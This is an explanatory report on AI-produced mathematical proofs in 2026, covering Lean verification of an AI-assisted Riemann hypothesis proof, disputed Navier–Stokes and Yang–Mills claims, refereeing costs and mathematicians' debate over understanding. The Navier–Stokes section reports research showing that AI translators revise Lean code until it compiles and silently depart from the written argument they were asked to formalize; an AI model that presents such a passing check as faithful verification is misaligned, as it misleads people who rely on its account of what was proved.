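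| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | They ran four further kernels | All four accepted the proof |

Andrew Sutherland compiled the code first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University. Compiling took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the kernels then checked the compiled code much faster, with nanoda taking about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three.

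These two checkers worked from an export, a plain list of definitions and proof steps. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that this kept them away from any malicious code in the original files. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. A day later some checks had not finished, including the kernel stages of the official Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. No check rejected the proof. Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero", and that seems fair. For the proof to be wrong, several separately written programs would have to share a flaw, or have different flaws that all happened to let the same 17 million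 lines pass.

The volunteers also combined the proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is. The inequality is that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,877. For 5,040, the sum is 19,344 and the limit is about 19,237, so the inequality fails. The derivation passed a full Comparator run. It also helps check the statement, because Robin's inequality uses only elementary ideas and a reader can verify its wording without knowing what the zeta function is.

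On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines and a more readable version of about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems as the original. The compact version builds in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer that already has Mathlib, so anyone with a decent computer can now check it. ITHome reports that it passed Comparator and the independent kernels, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished his own checks of it the next day.

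### What the generalized version covers

One of the five theorems is the Riemann hypothesis. The other four concern Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, much as they use the zeta function to study all primes. The version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions also rules out Siegel zeros. Sutherland's checks covered all five theorems, but the two communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis.

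Mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much wider families of functions. Theorems that assume it for those families are still conditional. In a note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he expects the method to extend further.

The company Axiom Math announced one such extension on 29 November, to functions attached to certain larger number systems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code compiles but relies on three extra axioms, each standing for a theorem from the literature. Somebody still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems. By Rute's rule of thumb, three axioms make the extension eight times as hard to trust.

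### The Clay Institute's position

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute will consider an award only after a solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

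International Business Times Australia reports that the institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". They were written for proofs that people publish, read and gradually come to accept. In this case, most of the reasons for accepting the proof were available within two days, before there was anything to publish.

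### Masullo's 940 pages

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. The draft is 940 pages long and aims to prove a wider version of the hypothesis than Alpöge's. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, had been reading it for months, and they had planned to spend another year on it.

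About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* notes that he gave no details and took no position on whether the strategy works. Conrad called the proof credible and without major gaps, according to the New York Times article reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Masullo himself said the proof was not fit for submission.

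The draft is also incomplete, which more careful checking can't fix. Rzeczpospolita reports that on page 522 Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. In a Lean file, that gap would have been a "sorry", which Lean would have flagged automatically, but a reader of the manuscript has to reach page 522 to find it.

The eight hours and Conrad's months were spent on different tasks, so they don't show that AI is a far faster referee. One confirmed error shows that a proof needs repair, but accepting the proof requires checking all of it. At one hour per page, that would take 940 hours, more than half a working year. AI models can shorten the search for errors, but when they find none, the proof may still be wrong. People also have to confirm each reported problem, since a model may have misread a correct step.

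### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, with a written paper and a Lean proof. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed after a finite time. OpenAI's result is that the flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official wording of the prize problem allows.

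Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same question and posted papers on related equations the same day. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Checking the proof cannot settle this dispute, which is about how people treated each other and who deserves credit.

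A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof differs from the paper. They illustrate how this can happen with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a "proof" that wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. Astra's Lean proof compiled, but it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor can be negative when x is at least −1. The Lean proof is valid, so the theorem is true, but the argument Astra was asked to translate is still wrong.

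Their first example from OpenAI's paper is an estimate in Lemma 8.6, which limits how sharply the solution of an equation can vary. In the written version, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of the input are enough to bound the first m derivatives of the solution. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5. Both proofs split the input into waves and add up the waves' contributions, but they do so in different ways. In the paper, these contributions shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, and in Lean like the inverse fourth, which takes one more derivative to guarantee.

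The other example concerns pressure, in a part of the paper that shows two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds one term using a single measure of the difference between the two flows. The Lean version also uses a measure of how quickly that difference changes from place to place, and derives its bound differently. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

They attribute such mismatches to the way AI systems translate proofs. A system revises its Lean version until Lean accepts it, and nothing rewards staying close to the original. If the written argument has an error, the system can get Lean to accept its version only by departing from that argument.

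Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean check gives no assurance that OpenAI's written proof is right, so the proof needs refereeing like any other paper. They do not claim that it is wrong. The two mismatched estimates show that the Lean code can't be relied on as a check of every lemma in the paper, though two mismatches in more than 120 pages don't show that the whole argument is different. For example, a mathematician who took Lemma 8.6 from the paper and relied on m + 4 derivatives would have no Lean proof of that claim.

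Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, a machine has checked one proof and people can read the other, but neither can replace the other.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, because the general task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. That argument is about the worst cases, so it is little guide to how often translation goes wrong in practice. Their experiments suggest that AI can help find mismatches. They found checking such examples by hand very time-consuming, but when they asked Astra about the two passages, it described each discrepancy after a little over three minutes.

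On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a stronger result, for a fluid with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate (the record of a computation) that they had not yet released. Until they release it, neither a referee nor Lean can check the complete proof.

### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

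OpenAI has released even less about a result it announced on 26 October. It says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Physicists have used the theory successfully for decades without such a proof. Proving existence would solve only part of another Millennium Prize problem, which also asks for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

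The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has not published it. According to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. This may spare other people from reading a flawed proof, but it leaves all the checking to five people, whereas anyone could look for errors in the manuscripts OpenAI published earlier that month.

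Even a Lean proof of the Yang–Mills result would be harder to judge than one of the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function was already in Mathlib, and the hypothesis can be stated in a few lines. "Yang–Mills theory exists" means that some object satisfies a list of conditions, and mathematicians would have to agree on how to write those conditions in Lean. Most of the argument about whether OpenAI had solved the problem could then be about whether the Lean statement was the right one. For now, outsiders have no way to test the claim.

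### How much refereeing the October release needs

After OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from the October release, 719 remained. If an expert needs 20 hours to check each one, checking them all would take 14,380 hours, or about eight person-years at 1,800 working hours a year.

The figure of 20 hours per manuscript is an assumption. At 5 hours, the total would be 2 person-years, and at 50 hours it would be 20 person-years. Having a second reader for each manuscript, as in First Proof, would double the total.

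Mathematicians can't share the eight person-years of reading evenly. Split among 1,000 of the profession's many thousands of members, it would take each about 14 hours, but a number theorist usually can't referee a paper on operator algebras, and the few people who know a narrow topic may get ten manuscripts at once. The figure also covers only one release. A similar release every month would require 96 person-years of reading a year.

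Formalization could remove most of these hours. Suppose that a manuscript with a Lean proof needs only two hours, in which an expert reads the formal statement and its definitions, starts the standard checks and looks for earlier solutions. If the 42% share of main results with a Lean proof also holds for manuscripts, that is 302 of them:

| Manuscripts with a Lean proof | Expert hours | Person-years |
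|---|---|---|
| None | 14,380 | 8.0 |
| 302 of 719 | 8,944 | 5.0 |
| All 719 | 1,438 | 0.8 |

The last row may soon be realistic. The Next Web estimates that Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof draws on thousands of pages of literature, would have cost about $300,000 at list prices. Formalizing a typical manuscript should cost much less.

However, the two hours of checking show only that the stated theorem is true and probably new. They don't show whether the written argument is correct, which the Navier–Stokes case shows is a separate matter, or whether the paper credits the right people, which took expert readers to discover with OpenAI's August results. Anyone who wants to use the method, and not just the theorem, still has to read the paper, so those manuscripts still need most of the 20 hours.

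Formal proofs still need reviewing if people want to build on them in Lean. None of the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem can enter Mathlib as they stand. Mathlib's reviewers must be human, and they are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. The Next Web reports that Mathlib already had about 3,000 proposed changes waiting, including more than 600 in the active review queue.

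## Understanding proofs and building on them

A proof that passes every check establishes that a theorem is true. Mathematicians usually hope to learn more from it than that, and how much they learn affects what they can do next.

### What a proof supplies besides certainty

The first n odd numbers add up to n². One quick proof uses the general fact that this sum is given by a quadratic formula in n. Two quadratic formulas that agree at three values of n are identical, so we only need to check that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². The proof is complete, but it doesn't explain why the sums are squares.

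A drawing shows why adding up the odd numbers from 1 gives squares. Enlarging a square of 3 × 3 dots to 4 × 4 takes a new row of 3, a new column of 3 and one dot for the corner, which makes 7. Each enlargement takes the next odd number. The method also works for cubes. Enlarging a cube of side 1 to side 2 takes 7 small cubes, the next step takes 19 and the one after that 37, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 4³ = 64. A natural next question is which numbers add up to fourth powers. The quick proof could have confirmed the result about cubes, but only after somebody had guessed it.

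*Epistemic Value of Proof* questions the view that correctness is the ultimate goal of a proof, which it calls the Standard View. On that view, a machine that guarantees correctness would be the ideal source of proofs. Both proofs about odd numbers are correct, but most people would learn more from the drawing.

A proof can also depend on new definitions that turn out to be more useful than the theorem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own research in algebra. The theorem he considers his second best took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was suspecting that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of these definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and his definitions also appear in a 700-page book by others.

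The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports Tao's view that people who work slowly towards a proof also develop expertise, find new directions and record instructive dead ends. He thinks AI can help people get from hypothesis to result efficiently, but that they lose these other benefits.

### Theorems as a currency

In a 1994 essay, William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, rejecting the question of how they prove theorems, as Collas (2026) recounts in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

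Thurston drew on his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it because they thought he was solving everything. He believed plenty of good questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow for anyone who didn't already think as he did, and others saw little credit left to earn. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the background and his methods, and many mathematicians joined him.

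This is one man's account of two fields, and other things may have drawn people away from foliations. But it is useful evidence, from before AI, of what can happen when theorems appear faster than people can absorb them.

Bessis argues that mathematicians created value by introducing concepts, but could earn a living only by proving theorems. In his half-joking account of the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earn no points, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to those who prove the hardest theorems. Theorems are convenient for judging mathematicians because it is usually clear who proved one first, whereas it may take twenty years to see whether a definition was any good. If machines can produce theorems in bulk, theorems lose their value as a measure of mathematicians' work, even though mathematicians still need concepts as much as before.

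Bessis's own career complicates this argument. His definition helped settle a conjecture, which is one reason to think it was valuable, so theorems are also a way to test concepts.

Giving credit only for theorems can discourage explanation, as happened with the result Bessis considers his best. He had already left academia when he announced it in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and he never wrote down the proof. He hoped a young mathematician would develop it, but by claiming the result he had removed the incentive to do so. A company that releases an unexplained proof may have the same effect, unless mathematicians start giving more credit for explanations.

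### Digesting a proof

Nautilus describes digestion, in Tao's sense, as absorbing, simplifying and contextualizing a proof. In practice, this involves several tasks:

- **Extracting the main idea.** Somebody has to work out which few steps make the argument succeed and which are routine.
- **Simplifying.** A shorter route or weaker tools may be enough, as they were for the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.
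- **Relating the proof to known work.** This shows which ideas are new, who had the others first and why earlier attempts failed.
- **Teaching.** Lectures, notes and exercises let people who took no part in the work use its ideas.

The results on fluids that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted on 8 September illustrate the first task. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao by phone, and Tao (2026) then summarized the strategy in a short post. The strategy is to build a flow in stages, each time adding a small ripple with a very short wavelength. The existing flow makes the ripple grow exponentially until it dominates, while the ripple hardly affects the existing flow. The next stage does the same with an even finer ripple. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach, and Alpöge and Buckmaster extended it. A specialist who knows this much can ask which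 other equations would allow such growth before reading the estimates.

On 20 November, Tao (2026) listed three new results, from most to least well digested, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All three involved heavy use of AI. The Euler equations describe fluids without internal friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations include it.

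| Result | What people could read | What a computer had checked |
|---|---|---|
| A smooth Euler flow can break down with no outside force | a proof written for human readers | a Lean version |
| A smooth Navier–Stokes flow can do the same | a proof that relied on an unreleased computation | not the complete proof |
| The generalized Riemann hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions | a four-page note | 17 million lines of Lean |

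Ranking the results by certainty would give a different order, with the Riemann hypothesis above the Navier–Stokes result.

### How long digestion takes

Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to understand an AI-made proof, but there are a few reports. The quickest reported case was the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which people can verify by hand. Weinreich (2026) says in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that dozens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, though AI helped write many of them.

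Long arguments take longer to understand. By 8 September Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent several weeks reworking the AI-generated parts of their proofs, according to Tao, and they had to publish earlier than planned. This was their own work, so outsiders would probably have needed longer. Hindustan Times reports that two months after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians were still trying to follow it. According to Understanding AI, they will probably spend a few months studying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

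Teaching is slow even when a good written proof exists. Weinreich says that explaining a whole paper in detail to a sceptical audience often takes an entire graduate course. If each of the 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release needed one course, a hundred departments each teaching four a year would take about eleven months to cover them all. But few departments would have anyone who could teach these courses, and many of the results may not deserve one.

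### The Fields medallists' letter

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes the letter's main argument, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. Understanding takes time and depends on people talking to each other. A company that uses open problems to test its models needs only the solutions, so it can succeed by its own standard without helping anyone understand more.

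Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026) explains why the medallists expect harm rather than just indifference. When true and false claims appear ever faster, people find it harder to check them, notice new methods and connect them with earlier work. Announcing solutions before anyone can study them properly also makes it harder to credit earlier ideas and detect plagiarism. 정's *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (2026) reports that the letter compares mathematics to fertile soil, which mass production could destroy before new ideas grow. But the medallists do not reject AI, and accept that it can improve and speed up research.

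More than 7,200 people had endorsed the letter by 16 September, and about 8,000 by the end of the month. Tao, one of the 25, put the point more strongly in an October lecture. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* quotes him as saying that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful" to mathematics in the long term.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Levent Doğan accepts the medallists' view of understanding but thinks they blame the wrong people. He points out that mathematicians have long judged each other by counting papers, and finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He regrets that the letter did not call for different rewards. Thirty-two mathematicians have since done so in Harvard CMSA's *Report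 of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which says that academic incentives must change as the relative value of different kinds of work changes.

### Unreadable papers and lost practice

Many complaints are that people can't read AI-written papers. Hindustan Times calls the papers released by AI companies "almost impenetrable to human minds", and the mathematician writing in Nautilus says that most of OpenAI's October papers are not understandable. That is a broad claim about 722 manuscripts in many fields, but several other mathematicians have made similar complaints. Sang-il Oum of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science told 정 that he also sees more papers by people without mathematical training who have used AI to find a small counterexample and don't understand their own papers.

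Authors normally vouch for their arguments, and Brian Conrad objects to releasing a proof that its author doesn't understand, even if the proof is correct. In the article that Off the Kuff reproduces, he calls Alpöge's release of the Riemann proof "frankly completely outrageous" for this reason.

Weinreich believes that better AI writing would make matters worse, because mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves. He describes an experiment in which Ronnie Cheng finished an ordinary specialist paper and, before releasing it, gave the same problem to an AI system called Danus. Cheng and two colleagues report that Danus found an equivalent proof and wrote its own paper without seeing Cheng's. Weinreich thinks that if Cheng had used Danus from the start, the literature would have gained the same theorem, but Cheng would have understood it less well.

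Doctoral students may lose the most. A good thesis problem is new but within reach of a careful beginner, and Nautilus reports that AI can now solve many such problems. A student could still solve one without AI, but would get little credit for a result that AI could produce in an afternoon. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, worries about even earlier stages of training. He told 정 that students need to get stuck on exercises and work their way out, but they are strongly tempted to use AI, which gives them one solution when several would show them different points of view.

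According to Weinreich, Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he didn't know how to guarantee them a research career. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that in September Ken Ono, who works for Axiom Math, told about 150 students and academics at Berkeley that their future profession might not exist. The audience was angry and frustrated. If such warnings put students off, fewer people will eventually be able to understand proofs, while machines produce more of them.

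Several proposals would reward skills besides finding proofs. Nautilus reports that many mathematicians want doctoral students to digest a solution and explain it to others, not just find it. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) want courses to put more emphasis on posing problems, communicating ideas and criticizing supposed proofs. Weinreich suggests that anyone who shows full command of a paper should be able to become its co-owner, even after publication. It is too early to know whether students who mainly digest proofs will become as good at research as those who had to find their own.

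### Three replies

András Juhász of Oxford, one of the mathematicians behind the knot theorem of 2021, rejects the idea that AI should leave some problems to people. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematics should add to public knowledge, not give researchers a rewarding experience. If AI could find a cure for cancer in weeks, nobody would accept researchers refusing it because they valued what they learned from experiments. Excluding AI withholds a benefit if mathematical problems matter to the public, and if they don't, it is hard to justify paying people to solve them.

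Juhász adds that a readable AI proof gives people new techniques to study and generalize, and that solving a problem usually leads to deeper questions. He also notes that the profession gave its highest rewards for solving old problems until AI became good at it, and that people started describing problems as mere proxies only after that.

This is a strong argument against banning AI, but the medallists did not ask for a ban. The comparison with medicine also holds only partly, because patients can benefit from a drug without knowing how it works, while a theorem in pure mathematics mostly helps other mathematicians, who may need to understand its proof. Juhász's argument that people can study the techniques depends on having a readable proof, and the Riemann proof came without a readable version.

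Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies to the medallists that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, has a proof thousands of pages long, more than any one person can fully absorb. Other mathematicians still use the list, and have gone through it case by case to prove that two elements are enough to generate any finite simple group. Nguyen thinks interpreting an AI-made proof may take many mathematicians working together, which could make them think harder about what is worth understanding.

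Understanding sometimes comes later. Alpöge expects other people to simplify his proof massively, perhaps very soon, but that may not happen. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, and forty years later nobody had found a proof short enough to check by hand.

AI may also explain its own proofs. Doğan sees no reason to assume that it will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay fundamentally limited in other ways. In one prominent example, Tao has already published an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample that, as he disclosed, relied on AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich considers this a bad sign. He compares it to a trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but is only a messenger.

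That is a fair objection to giving the messenger credit for the ideas. It matters less to a reader, who can learn from a good explanation whoever wrote it. The bigger problem is knowing whether the explanation is right. Lean checks the proof but not the explanation, and the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code shows that a readable account may describe a different argument from the one Lean checked. One practical test is whether readers can use the explanation to do something new. For example, anyone who has understood the drawing of the squares should be able to work out the sum 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 without adding.

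### What the advisory group recommends

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, all mathematicians, and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It formed in September 2026 after OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that restricts what they say publicly.

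The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If companies do so anyway and a mathematician fully understands the resulting paper, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. For results that nobody understands yet, the group recommends that the company:

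- search the literature and cite related ideas, even if the model found them independently
- have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction
- deposit the papers in a repository that no AI company controls
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalize the proof as far as possible, and say what is missing
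- explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve
- help pay for the work of understanding the results, and let established nonprofit institutions distribute the money

Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI said it had followed the group's advice in its October release, except for the request to stop testing, which it did not follow because it wants to keep evaluating its internal models. But the company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 results.

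The last recommendation could cost little compared with what companies spend on computing. Reading the October manuscripts would cost $1.2 million if it took eight person-years at $150,000 each. Digesting them would cost more, but OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems alone. Finding suitable readers may be harder than finding the money. Capucci (2026) also highlights the group's view that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models.

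### Using a theorem nobody understands

Nautilus claims that people can't apply mathematics if they don't know why it works. They often do need to know why a proof's method works before they can use it elsewhere, but they can apply a theorem without knowing why it's true.

In 1976 Gary Miller described a test for whether a whole number n is prime. It raises a smaller number a to certain powers and checks whether the remainders on division by n are possible for a prime. One failure shows that n is not prime. If the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, a number that passes for every a up to 2(ln n)² must be prime. A 100-digit number requires trying about 106,000 values. Alpöge's code also proves this version of the hypothesis, so Miller's test no longer depends on an unproved assumption, and nobody has to understand the 17 million lines of code to use the test. The practical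 gain is small, because computers already use a faster version that tries a few random values and has a tiny risk of error.

Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, readable or not, would also remove that assumption from the many other theorems that rely on it. A machine can use the statement just as easily, since a new Lean proof only has to cite the theorem.

In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields. It limits how many solutions an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1 can have when only remainders on division by a prime matter. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary method of proving this limit for many such equations. He built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every value of x that gives a solution, just as x² is zero twice at x = 0. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each of these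 values of x counts as ten zeros, at most 100 values of x can give solutions.

Stepanov's theorem was weaker than what Weil had already proved, but its proof gave Alpöge a method to adapt, which Weil's statement alone would not have done. In the announcement that thezvi quotes, Alpöge calls his argument a descendant of Stepanov's. Adapting the method was difficult because mathematicians normally detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetitions with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

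It is less clear whether machines can reuse a method before people have understood it, but one case suggests they might. According to thezvi, Alpöge's timeline begins with OpenAI's 6 October announcement about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends with the generalized Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. If he and Claude took the idea from OpenAI's work, a method from an AI-made result contributed to a much bigger proof within six weeks. An expert was still guiding the work, since Alpöge says he chose the setting in which Claude then overtook him.

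A better test would give two copies of the same prover the same open problems. One copy could read proofs that people don't yet understand, and the other could read only the theorems those proofs establish. If the first copy solved clearly more problems, that would be good evidence that machines can build on the methods in such proofs before people understand them.

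## How much a prover speeds up different fields

A faster prover saves only the time that people would have spent on proving. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made a similar point about computers, that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. Amdahl's law expresses this as a formula. If proving takes a share p of the working time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

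1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Here 1 − p is the work that stays the same, and p/s is what remains of the proving.

If a project takes 100 hours and 40 of them are spent on proving, a prover that is 100 times faster cuts those 40 hours to 24 minutes. The other 60 hours remain, so the project takes 60.4 hours and is 1.66 times faster.

| Share of time spent proving | Speed-up if proving is 100 times faster | Speed-up if proofs are instant |
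|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 3.26 | 3.33 |

Proving probably takes between 25% and 60% of a pure mathematician's research hours, so a prover would speed up research by a factor of between 1.33 and 2.46. Beyond a certain point, a better prover makes little difference. If proving takes 40% of the hours, a prover only 10 times faster already gives a speed-up of 1.56.

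New work created by the prover matters much more. If checking machine-written proofs adds 30 hours to the same project, the project takes 90.4 hours and the speed-up falls from 1.66 to 1.11. With about 40 hours of new checking, the gain disappears. If formal proofs cut the new checking to 5 hours, the speed-up rises back to 1.53.

### Where the formula fails

Amdahl's law describes a worker who does one task after another. A prover can help a mathematician even if it is slower than she is, because it doesn't take up her time. Suppose a project takes her 100 hours, 40 of them on a proof, and the prover needs 80 hours for that proof. With s = 0.5, the formula gives 0.71, a slowdown. But if she works on something else while the prover runs, each project takes 60 hours of her time, and she finishes 1.67 times as many. She can also run many provers at once, as OpenAI did with its 4,000 problems.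 The formula doesn't apply to a proof she would never have found herself, because there is no original time to compare with.

AI also speeds up tasks other than proving. The Decoder reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would previously have taken him weeks. If everything except proving also becomes twice as fast, the 100-hour project takes 30.4 hours and the speed-up rises to 3.29. A prover alone could speed the project up by at most 1.67 times, because the other 60 hours of work would remain.

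People also change what they work on, which affects how much a prover raises their output. A mathematician with 1,000 hours a year might do five projects that are 70% proving and five that are 20% proving, each lasting 100 hours. With the prover, each project of the first kind takes 30.7 hours and each of the second takes 80.2. If she keeps the same mix, she can finish 18 projects a year instead of 10. She can finish 32 if she does only the first kind, or 12 if she does only the second.

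Noga Alon told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve Erdős problems because he sees no point now that AI solves them (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*).

Finally, proving results faster can change how long the other tasks take. If a mathematician needs 10 extra hours to learn what she would have learned from struggling with the proof, the speed-up falls from 1.66 to 1.42. But a quick disproof can save her from building on a false conjecture. If this saves 10 of the other 60 hours, the speed-up rises to 1.98 instead. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

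### Paper counts in 2026

If AI already makes mathematicians much more productive, they should be writing more papers. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted papers on arXiv, the website where most mathematicians post their work before a journal publishes it. The mathematics section listed 47,127 papers from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025.

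Submissions to arXiv as a whole rose by 26.8%, so much of this rise was not specific to mathematics. Nee and colleagues therefore compared mathematics with a combination of other arXiv sections, weighted to match its submissions closely until the end of 2025. From this, they expected 42,113 mathematics papers, and the actual number was 11.9% higher. Other reasonable versions of the comparison put the excess between 9.6% and 14.9%.

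The 11.9% doesn't isolate AI's contribution. It would be too low because researchers in the comparison fields use AI too, but it could be too high because something other than AI may have raised the figure for mathematics. arXiv also tightened its rules for new authors around the start of the year, after a surge of unscientific submissions, which probably held the numbers down.

The number of active authors rose by 17%, so submissions per author rose by about 14%. The average would rise by this much if every author became 14% more productive, or if one in five became 70% more productive and the rest did not change. Some evidence suggests a small, very productive group. The number of authors with at least ten submissions in eight months rose from 107 to 289, and the highest individual total rose from 20 to 44. Among authors with at least five submissions, 267 had submitted no mathematics in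 the same months of the previous two years, up from 90 in 2025.

These figures measure output, whether or not the results are correct or useful. If the number of papers rises by a third and the total time for refereeing stays the same, referees have a quarter less time for each paper. The counts also stop in August, before OpenAI's large release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they show little about the effect of the strongest provers.

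The number of papers increased in 29 of 30 branches of mathematics, but combinatorics, which studies finite structures such as networks, grew faster than any other large branch. Its count grew by 57%, from about 2,800 papers to 4,400.

### What decides a field's gain

Combinatorics had a large stock of well-posed problems. Erdős's problems were scattered over more than 1,000 papers until Thomas Bloom began collecting them on his website in 2023. Where Erdős had stated a problem unclearly, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. Quanta Magazine reports that AI companies then realized they could use the list as a benchmark. In a field without such a list, somebody has to find the problems and state them precisely before a prover can start.

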